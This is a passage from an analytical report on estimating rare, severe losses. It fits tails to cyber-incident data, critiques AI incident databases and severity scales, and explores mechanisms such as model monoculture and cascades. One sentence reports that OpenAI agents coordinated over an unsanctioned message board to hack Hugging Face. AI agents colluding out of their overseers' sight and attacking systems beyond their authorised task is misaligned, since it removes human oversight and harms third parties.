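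Peters and colleagues therefore used a trimmed Hill estimator, which drops the largest losses and reweights the rest so the estimate stays correct on average if the data follow an exact power law. In finance and in administrative services, any trimming brought ξ well below 1, which implies a finite mean. They call these tails light, though a positive ξ still means a heavy tail. In the information sector, professional services and public administration, the tails stayed very heavy at many settings, but the estimates varied a lot with the number of losses dropped.

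The trimmed estimator corrects for the losses it leaves out, so if ξ falls sharply when the largest losses are trimmed, those losses were bigger than the rest of the tail would predict. They could be recording errors or dragon kings, which are real extreme losses with a separate cause. Dropping them is sensible if they are errors but a serious mistake if they are real, and the estimator cannot distinguish between the two.

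The best evidence for a finite mean comes from France. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed 60,985 losses that victims reported to the Gendarmerie Nationale, the police force for rural and outlying areas. They fitted a lognormal distribution to ordinary losses and a generalised Pareto distribution to those above a threshold of about €10,000, chosen by an algorithm. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.24, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. Their 95% range, from 1.21 to 1.26, shows only how much the estimate moved when they left out a tenth of the data at a time. The Hill estimator at the same threshold gave 1.04, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.8.

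These victims were mostly individuals and small businesses, who have less to lose than a multinational company. The data's roughly 2,000 losses above €10,000 are therefore good evidence about household and small-business losses but weak evidence about billion-dollar ones. Unlike much of the Advisen data, though, the police data don't depend on a loss being newsworthy.

Selective publicity could explain part of the gap between the two sources. If the chance that a loss becomes public rose tenfold for every thousandfold increase in its size, the tail exponent in the public record would be about 0.33 too low, and a true exponent of 1.24 would appear as 0.91. The chance of publicity cannot exceed 100%, so the distortion must end at some loss size, but it could affect most of the range of the Advisen losses.

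### Ordinary software failures

Reliable data on the cost of ordinary software failures are scarce. The Advisen database has two categories for them, and Shevchenko and colleagues report averages for both and for malicious data breaches.

| Type of event | Losses recorded | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and implementation errors | 63 | $17.1 million | $0.80 million |
| Processing errors | 44 | $76.6 million | $0.66 million |
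| Malicious data breaches | 858 | $22.1 million | $0.50 million |

Configuration and implementation errors happen when staff maintain or upgrade systems, and they typically cause outages. Processing errors include bugs that mishandle orders or purchases. On these figures, accidents can cost as much as attacks. The mean loss from processing errors is 116 times the median, which suggests a heavy tail.

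But 44 losses are too few to estimate a tail exponent reliably, and even the averages depend on which records the analyst keeps. Malavasi and colleagues kept 39 of the processing errors, and the median rose to $2.6 million. Peters and colleagues selected different records, and their mean for configuration errors was $6.1 million, about a third of the figure in the table. Small outages rarely make the news, so the typical software failure probably costs much less than any of these medians.

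### Catastrophes with many victims

Losses listed company by company can hide the largest events, in which one piece of malware or one faulty update hits thousands of companies at once. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events from 1998 to 2024 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion. The email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) together account for about 40% of that total, at $73 billion each. NotPetya, the 2017 malware that the US government called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, cost $13 billion, less than the list's average. It was also below average in Johansmeyer's earlier count of 21 events, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*.

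The Hill estimator gives a tail exponent of 0.5 for all 24 figures and 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.3, for the ten events above $10 billion. The estimates may differ because the tail steepens at large sizes or because the list is missing events near its lower limit. There are too few events to tell which.

The estimates are also unreliable, as Johansmeyer admits. They come from 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the worst computer viruses in history. The only source for the Chernobyl virus of 1998 gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion. Published estimates run from $3 billion to $57 billion for NotPetya, and from $1 billion to $15.8 billion for the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

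The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows that losses from recent events are no easier to estimate. A faulty update to the company's security software disabled computers at many organisations at once. Johansmeyer found estimates from $1 billion to $5.4 billion and chose $1.7 billion, from the analytics firm Cyence. The highest estimate, from another specialist firm, Parametrix, covered only the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Johansmeyer rejected it largely because it conflicted with the insurance industry's estimates of insured losses. If Parametrix was right, the worldwide cost was more than three times the $1.7 billion on Johansmeyer's list.

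Isolated mistakes of this kind barely change an estimated exponent, as with the unreliable death tolls of old wars. Errors that differ between periods matter more. For the three costliest events, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, Johansmeyer relied on figures from Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Fourteen of the 24 events and 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004. Johansmeyer takes the decline since then as a sign that cybersecurity has matured. If Mi2g exaggerated these losses, however, the true decline was smaller and the true tail may be lighter.

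### Small catastrophes in insurance claims

Six catastrophes in a decade are far too few to fit a tail. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies smaller events of the same kind. These "cyber kittens" hit at least two organisations and cost less than $1 billion in total. The researchers used a language model to identify which cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 were part of a wider event, and to name the event. This produced more than 150 events, linked to more than 5,000 claims. A hand check of 300 linked claims found four errors.

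Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, because policies have deductibles and upper limits. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the dataset. The four events from Johansmeyer's list that fall in the period are all among the ten largest by this measure. But the measure matches cost only loosely. MOVEit had the most victims, while CrowdStrike, the most expensive of the four by Johansmeyer's figures, came third.

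The weighted victim counts comfortably passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law. The probability density had an exponent of 1.74, so a = 0.74, and an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. (The paper's equation for this step has 10 to the power −1.74, which would make such events 55 times rarer, but the correct power is −0.74.) The abstract gives a range of five to seven times, which corresponds to values of a between about 0.70 and 0.85.

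Henderson and colleagues also compared the power law with a lognormal and with a power law that has a cut-off. Both alternatives fitted slightly better on average across 10,000 resampled datasets, but the differences were not statistically significant. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. From the 10,000 fits, they calculated how often to expect events much larger than MOVEit. The last column of the table shows the frequencies from a single power law with a = 0.74 and the same starting point.

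| Size relative to MOVEit | Mean return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Return period with a = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 27.8 | 40.2 | 23 |
| 100 times | 205.9 | 621.0 | 127 |
| 250 times | 474.1 | 1,904.4 | 250 |
| 1,000 times | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | 697 |

For an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, the standard deviation of the return period is three times the mean, so the data barely constrain it. Averaging return periods also makes large events look too rare, because expected losses depend on yearly frequency. Suppose two equally plausible fits give return periods of 50 and 400 years. The average return period is 225 years, but the average frequency is one event every 89 years. The mean in the last row also looks like a mistake. An average of power laws must climb at least as steeply from 250 to 1,000 times the size of MOVEit as it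 did from 100 to 250 times, so the mean should be nearly 1,700 years or more.

Over the longer record, Henderson and colleagues count nine events in 28 years that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, if MOVEit cost $1 billion. Their model implies only one in that time. They respond that most of these events happened before 2005 and that MOVEit may have cost more than $1 billion. But three have happened since 2005, which is one every seven years. The model matches recent history better if MOVEit cost $2 billion, because no event since 2005 has cost $20 billion or more.

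### The losses beyond $200 billion

To turn victim counts into dollars, Henderson and colleagues assume that MOVEit cost $2 billion. An event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion and happen about once in 206 years. They call such a loss massive "but by no means crippling" to the global insurance market, and treat it as encouraging evidence that insurers can accept cyber risk.

The $200 billion figure is an upper bound only in the sense that it rounds up the cost of MOVEit. It is the minimum loss for the group of events that happen once in 206 years. Under a power law with a = 0.74, half the events that exceed $200 billion also exceed $510 billion, and 18% exceed $2 trillion.

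Under the same power law, events ten times as large are 5.5 times rarer, so each range of sizes contributes about 1.8 times (10/5.5) as much to expected loss as the range one-tenth as large. The table starts from one event of at least $2 billion every 4.2 years.

| Cost of event | Return period at the lower end | Expected loss per year from this range |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion to $20 billion | 4.2 years | $1.1 billion |
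| $20 billion to $200 billion | 23 years | $2.0 billion |
| $200 billion to $2 trillion | 127 years | $3.7 billion |
| $2 trillion to $20 trillion | 697 years | $6.7 billion |

Each range of losses adds about 80% as much to the expected loss as all smaller events combined, until something cuts off the tail. Someone who plans only for losses up to $200 billion may therefore be leaving out most of the expected loss. The pattern holds across the paper's stated values of a, from 0.70 to 0.85, where each range contributes 1.4 to 2.0 times as much as the one before.

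The result is more sensitive to counting victims instead of money. If the cost of an event grows with the 0.76 power of the number of victims, as in one formula for stolen records, the exponent for cost rises to about 0.98, and each range of event sizes contributes almost the same amount. If costs grow more slowly than the 0.74 power, the exponent passes 1 and the contributions shrink as events get larger. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record does fall in larger breaches, but no one has measured how the cost per victim changes across events like MOVEit and CrowdStrike.

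They also argue that feedback limits the worst damage. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached shut down their computers. Many early forecasts of Covid-19 infections were too high because they ignored how people change their behaviour as danger grows. Johansmeyer adds that cyber damage is easier to reverse than storm damage. Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of places needing physical repair, many of them hard to reach.

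Feedback of this kind takes time to work, so it can slow malware that spreads from one company to the next but offers little protection when a faulty update reaches every customer almost at once. Reversibility still helps in that case if backups survive and the outage does no lasting harm. Both arguments are good reasons to expect a cut-off, and the slightly better fit of the curves that fall faster than a power law is further evidence for one, but neither argument establishes the size of loss at which it comes.

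The comparison with natural disasters has a similar gap. Henderson and colleagues note that five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $100 billion each, after inflation, and two cost more than $200 billion. A natural disaster of at least $200 billion therefore happens about once a decade, far more often than a cyber event of that size does in their model. This is good evidence that society can absorb a $200 billion cyber loss, but it doesn't show how often a cyber event would cost $2 trillion.

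Researchers who build scenarios instead of fitting curves disagree widely about how large a cyber loss could be. Henderson and colleagues cite a study of six extreme scenarios with losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Johansmeyer cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, but doubts that such a sparse historical record can support it. If losses followed the power law with a = 0.74 up to a maximum of $35 billion, events above $2 billion would cost an average of $1.5 billion a year. With a maximum of $3.5 trillion, they would cost an average of $8.1 billion a year.

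## What can AI incident records tell us about rare, severe harm?

Researchers who study cyber losses have thousands of dollar figures, though the largest are unreliable. Public records of AI incidents are mainly news reports sorted by type of harm, with severity rated on a scale if at all. No one appears to have published a power-law or other heavy-tailed fit to AI losses in money or deaths. The records are more informative about common harms than rare ones, but even the counts of common harms depend on what journalists choose to cover.

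### How an event enters the record

People submit news reports of harm to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review them and group them into incidents. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Its incident numbering has since reached at least 1,697. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically and also covers hazards, meaning events that could have caused harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database but collects none of its own, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

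AI incident databases miss events that nobody publicises. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users report too few incidents. The databases also miss slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents and noted that the databases define an incident as a single event. A system that does a little damage to each of a million people over several years may therefore never be recorded.

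California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which gives researchers a rare chance to check what the news misses. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never gained more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and it was not statistically significant even after allowing for reporting delays of up to six months. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose because of the press coverage.

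Incident databases also differ in what they count as one event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those came from two entries, one of which covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The tail of this data could look light or extremely heavy depending on whether an analyst counts entries, people or conversations.

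### Why severity ratings cannot give a tail exponent

The MIT tracker rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental harm. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so every incident has 30 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. A 2018 incident involving airline passengers and crew is rated 4 for direct physical harm, and one involving warehouse workers in the same year is rated 2. The first is rated as more severe, but the scale doesn't measure whether it was twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

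An analyst cannot calculate a tail exponent from severity ratings without knowing the ratio of harm between one rating and the next. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports some of the ratings from a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and ten were rated 5. At most 332 were therefore rated 2 or higher, about 33 times as many as were rated 5. The exponent implied by these counts depends on the ratios for the three steps from 2 to 5.

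| Assumed meaning of one step up the scale | Implied tail | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the loss | Power law, a ≈ 0.5 | Infinite |
| Three times the loss | Power law, a ≈ 1.1 | Finite |
| Twice the loss | Power law, a ≈ 1.7 | Finite |
| A fixed extra sum | Roughly exponential | Finite |

The same ratings could therefore come from a distribution with a thin tail or one with an infinite mean. Assigning a dollar range to each rating would help, but the top rating has no upper limit. The ten incidents rated 5 could have cost similar amounts, or one could have cost more than the other nine combined, and estimates of extreme losses depend on which is true.

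Giudici and colleagues accept that the ratings only rank incidents, and they measure "concentration". For each kind of harm, they count the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5 and calculate how unevenly those counts are spread. Their index therefore doesn't show whether a few events account for most of the harm, which is what "concentration" usually suggests. Environmental harm has the highest index, 0.461, because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. The index would be about the same if those incidents had all been rated 5, because it doesn't depend on whether the most common rating is high or low.

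A separate concentration index measures how far direct ratings lean towards the top of the scale. Malicious content ranks highest on it and environmental harm lowest. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration does not mean greater severity, yet they suggest that the most concentrated harms may deserve closer attention from planners setting priorities. The index provides little support for that suggestion and no evidence that environmental losses are heavy-tailed.

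Scores can also mix actual harm with assumed harm. When a report didn't say whether anyone had been hurt, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they treated the decision as wrong and seriously harmful. Assuming the worst is reasonable for a catalogue of what can go wrong, but it would distort an estimate of how often severe harm happens.

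### The 96% of self-driving incidents rated negligible or minor

Abraham and colleagues also examined the severity of 75 self-driving and driver-assistance incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible and 39 minor, together 96% of the total. Three were rated substantial and none severe. On its face, this distribution looks thin-tailed.

But the ratings came from a field meant to record the impact on national security. The three incidents rated substantial were directions from the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018 received lower ratings than the allegations about Tesla's marketing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the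 injury scales that road-safety researchers use.

The choice of scale matters a great deal because a few incidents can dominate the total score. Abraham and colleagues gave the four ratings weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, for a total of 180 across the 75 incidents. Rating the two fatal crashes as severe would raise that total by more than half. Abraham and colleagues also found that the weighted score rose over the period while the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, though the rise was not statistically significant at the usual level. Both fatal crashes happened in the first half of the period, so correcting their ratings would weaken the rise.

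### Losses in dollars and lawsuits

A few sources do give amounts. The insurance start-up Testudo put median damages in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025). Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement of the same year, which Econofact counts among AI's major legal settlements, was 375 times as large. Given that settlement, the claim that there has been no billion-dollar AI loss can be true only if it excludes legal settlements. But a median and one extreme case are far too little data to fit a tail, and a payment for copying books is weak evidence of what a malfunctioning system might cost.

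Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* comes closer to giving a loss distribution. The company, which sells deepfake detection, counted 289 consumer frauds with $1.34 billion in losses and 41 corporate frauds with $74.9 million. The largest consumer fraud was $700 million, or 52% of the consumer total, and the largest corporate fraud was $35 million, or 47% of the corporate total. Only about 49 of the consumer frauds have a dollar figure. If those losses followed an exponential distribution, the largest would make up about 9% of the total on average.

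A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but the figures are too weak to establish one. The headline total of $1.28 billion is smaller than the consumer losses alone. The $700 million may also be the total one scheme took from many victims, in which case it isn't comparable to a single victim's loss.

In October 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reported on a larger study, covering 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that merely use AI hardly feature in it. They may have suffered few losses so far, or may have kept them quiet, and the two possibilities have very different implications for insurers. Counts of incidents and lawsuits describe frequency, but to estimate a tail, researchers would need the amount lost in each case, including cases that ended privately.

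Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) concludes that past data will often be a weak basis for modelling the most important future AI risks, and suggests that disclosure rules could help. Existing rules will add little to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports.

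### Are incidents becoming rarer per use?

Incident counts could rise just because people use AI more. To allow for this, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents with an index of use, as a rough equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It sets both indexes at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had grown to 3.77, roughly 100% a year, and the usage index to 19.26, roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%.

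The incident index averages four series:

- reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on material it reported to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on material it reported to the same centre
- lawsuits, of which there were 173 over the three years

The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

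These series measure very different things. A banned account may be a harm prevented, and a lawsuit is an allegation. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so the incident index grows faster than the actual number of incidents. But journalists lose interest as AI failures become routine, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that this growing under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of greater public attention. If the share of incidents reaching the public record dropped from one in ten in 2023 to one in fifty in 2025, that alone would explain the entire recorded fall. A change that large seems unlikely in two years, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

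A change in the mix of uses can also lower the ratio. If all incidents came from a few risky uses, which grew 3.77-fold while harmless uses grew much faster, the ratio would fall by 80% even though no use had become safer. The usage index is vulnerable to this problem because Google runs AI on ordinary searches, which adds a huge amount of activity with little chance of serious harm.

To test the result, the analysts removed one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version without news reports and lawsuits, mainly because the company figures hardly go back to 2023. The finding therefore depends on including at least one of those two series, both of which rely on outsiders learning about an incident. Some of the published versions also conflict with the description of the indices as simple averages. Removing one of four positive series can raise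 their average by at most a third, in this case from 3.77 to 5.03, but the appendix gives 5.94 for the version without news reports.

The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%. The combined index implies a fall of more than half each year. Better detection at OpenAI could be hiding some of its progress, and the comparison covers only one year, but the gap is a reason to treat the 80% figure as evidence only of the direction of change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* draws no stronger conclusion, and adds that the distribution of losses can't be inferred from the ratio.

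### How the rate can fall while expected harm rises

Mengesha and colleagues found a trend in the same direction using a different method. Using OpenAI's published figures and several assumptions about other chatbots, they estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60% to 33%, but the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Under their framework, this trend counts as "mitigating", but they caution that harm can still be large and growing under that label.

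Expected harm can grow faster than the number of incidents if incidents become more severe. Expected harm equals the amount of use times incidents per unit of use times average harm per incident. The incident index rose 3.77-fold, so expected harm rose by the same factor if average harm per incident did not change. Expected harm rose faster than use if average harm per incident grew to more than 5.1 times its earlier level.

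That could happen without a visible change in the typical incident. Suppose losses in both years follow a power law with a minimum of $100,000, and the tail exponent drops from 2 to 1.1.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | 1 | 19.26 |
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 |
| Median loss | $141,000 | $188,000 |
| Mean loss | $200,000 | $1.1 million |
| Expected harm per unit of use | 1 | 1.08 |
| Total expected harm | 1 | 20.7 |

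The median loss rises by only a third and incidents per unit of use fall by 80%, yet expected harm per unit of use rises slightly. Most records of a few hundred incidents would miss much of this increase, because it comes mainly from events larger than any they contain.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses a sequence of examples, from the Air Canada refund to wrongful-death suits, to infer that the tail has become heavier. Another example is Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But the largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more numerous, even if the tail gets no heavier. With a constant exponent of 1.5, a 3.77-fold increase in incidents makes the largest loss about 2.4 times as big. The jump from one refund to an alleged loss of tens of millions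 of dollars is far greater, but hand-picked examples are weak evidence of a trend. They also cover only recent kinds of AI, and the AI Incident Database includes deaths from well before 2022.

### What zero events prove

People often take comfort from the fact that a feared event has not happened. Statistics puts a limit on how much comfort is justified. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

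(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and it also works for periods of time. Three years without a billion-dollar event give an upper bound of 3/3, or one event a year. If such events happened once a year on average, three years would still pass without one 5% of the time. The record alone therefore can't exclude a rate of one a year, though that doesn't make it a good estimate.

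Growth in use weakens the bound further. Suppose people have used a system a billion times without a disaster, which gives a bound of three disasters per billion uses. If use then grows 19.26-fold, as in the usage index, the same bound allows up to 58 disasters over the next 19.26 billion uses.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. For a common-cause failure, such as a faulty update that disables every customer's system at once, it is better to count updates than conversations, even if there have been a billion conversations. Thirty updates without a disaster leave an upper bound of 10% on the probability of disaster per update.

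Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of flight-critical systems to occur less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate this. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous running for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers. Running several independently written programs does not avoid the problem, because the programs can share faults, and proving that they fail independently would take about as much testing.

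Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They showed that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without failure, and knows almost nothing else about it, should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. By the same reasoning, someone with no other evidence about billion-dollar AI events would give even odds that three years without one will be followed by three more. Knowledge of the design can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

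Matching human drivers' death rate requires less extreme reliability, but is still hard to demonstrate by testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The California data that Abraham and colleagues used cover 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. Even if no one had died over those miles, the record would be compatible with a death rate almost 12 times the human one.

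All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI developers change their systems constantly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Much of a three-year record therefore comes from much less capable systems working on shorter tasks, so it would be a mistake to count all three years in the formula as trials of today's models.

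### What incident rates are good for

The same California mileage is useful for studying ordinary crashes, even though it shows almost nothing about deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 49 over 23.4 million miles. If self-driving cars had half as many, the difference would be clear. Human drivers would cause only about 0.26 deaths over the same distance, too few for a comparison. We can therefore use incident rates to study frequent harms within a few years, provided someone reports every incident and measures exposure.

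Even incomplete records can show how things go wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used reports in the AI Incident Database to trace how deploying AI leads to harm. Journalists miss most incidents, but that matters less for studying how harm happens, because one well-documented case can reveal a weakness in many other systems.

Small incidents might also give warning of large ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest that milder incidents may precede every serious one, so responding quickly to them could prevent a catastrophe. Aviation has long worked this way, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a voluntary, anonymised reporting system for AI, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots and other aviation staff.

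Near misses can improve an estimate of rare harm if analysts break the event into stages. Suppose a company records 40 near misses a year in which only the last safeguard prevented a disaster. Because the safeguard held all 40 times, the upper bound on its chance of failing is 3 in 40, which still allows three disasters a year. Analysts could get the same bound on disasters from a year without one, even if they had no record of near misses. But if engineers can test the safeguard separately 10,000 times under realistic conditions and it never fails, the bound on its chance of failing drops to 3 in 10,000. At 40 near misses a year, that allows at most one disaster about every 83 years.

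This estimate covers only disasters that begin the same way as the recorded near misses. If a fault in a shared component could bypass the safeguard, neither the 40 near misses nor the 10,000 tests would reveal it. The estimate also depends on near misses continuing at the same rate and on the tests resembling what the safeguard will face. That resemblance is harder to ensure when an attacker is searching for an input that gets through.

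## Why might AI harms be heavy-tailed or jump suddenly?

No one appears to have fitted a tail to AI losses, so the case for heavy tails rests partly on mechanisms that could turn an ordinary fault into an enormous loss. Several are plausible, and tests or market data support some of them. Some mechanisms would produce a power law and others a milder heavy tail, while a threshold can make harm jump without a heavy tail.

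### One fault, many users

More than 80% of AI deployments depend on models from just three companies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A defect in one of these companies' models could reach, on average, about a quarter of all deployments. The actual share would probably be smaller, because customers use different versions and add their own checks.

A defect of this kind would add one huge loss to the record, like the shared component in the dragon-king example. A power law requires faults that affect widely varying numbers of firms. Suppose some faults affect one firm, others the 1,000 firms that share a tool, and others the million firms that share a model. If each kind is 100 times rarer than the one before, losses roughly follow a power law with a = 2/3.

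Firms may have good reasons to choose the same model anyway. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off, because everyone's mistakes coincide.

Buying models from different companies might not reduce shared errors much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

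Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of this agreement between models is harmless, since even perfect judges would all reject the weakest candidates.

It is hard to measure how much of the agreement comes from shared flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are weak evidence that the models share flaws, because the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 15% and 85%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation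 of 0.86.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar problem in the multiple-choice results. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their second experiment showed that allowing for difficulty can also hide correlation. They trained 40 closely related models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Analysed alone, these models seemed independent, because the statistical method attributed every shared mistake to a hard question. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added models of other types. The researchers could not tell which explanation is right for the commercial models.

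When AI models fail on the same question, they can harm many users at once, whether the models share a flaw or the question is just hard. The cause of the failure matters less for total harm than for the remedy, since switching to a different model helps only if that model can answer the question. The losses are simultaneous only when many users face the same question at about the same time, as they might during a market crash or an attack that sends everyone the same malicious message. Benchmarks give every model the same questions, so they don't measure how often users face the same question at once.

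AI agents can also fail together because they communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Failures that spread

In a cascade, one failure causes others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists cascading failures across connected infrastructure among the risks of building AI into large systems. How heavy the tail is depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The table assumes that this number follows a Poisson distribution with mean R and that the supply of systems never runs out.

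| R | Average number of failures in a cascade | Chance that more than 1,000 systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 40 |

At R = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with a = 0.5. When R is below 1, they follow the same law up to a cut-off, which is roughly 190 failures at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99, a modest increase in how tightly systems depend on one another, therefore makes a cascade of more than 1,000 failures about 1,700 times as likely. Without a measurement of R for networks of AI systems, this only shows what could happen.

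A harm that grows steadily until someone stops it can also follow a power law. Suppose malicious software doubles the number of infected computers every d hours, and defenders take D hours on average to stop it, with the same chance of success in every hour. Starting from one computer, the infection passes x computers only if it survives for d × log₂(x) hours. The chance of that is x^(−a), with

a = d / (D × ln 2)

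If the infection doubles every hour and defenders need an hour on average to stop it, a is 1.44. If they need two hours, a is 0.72, and the mean is infinite unless the infection runs out of computers. Slower defence therefore makes the tail heavier as well as raising the typical loss.

Economic effects can extend a cascade beyond the computers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage causes a slowdown that costs several trillion dollars. Insurers would make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. They did this for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the withdrawal froze construction and grounded aircraft. The scenario is not an estimate from loss data, and the paper's lead author works for an AI insurer. But the 2001 precedent suggests that very large losses may grow in ways that small ones do not.

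### Small factors that multiply

The harm from a faulty AI product might equal the number of users, times the share affected, times the days before anyone notices, times the harm per person per day. Multiplying many independent quantities tends to produce a lognormal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and adding many independent quantities tends to produce a bell curve.

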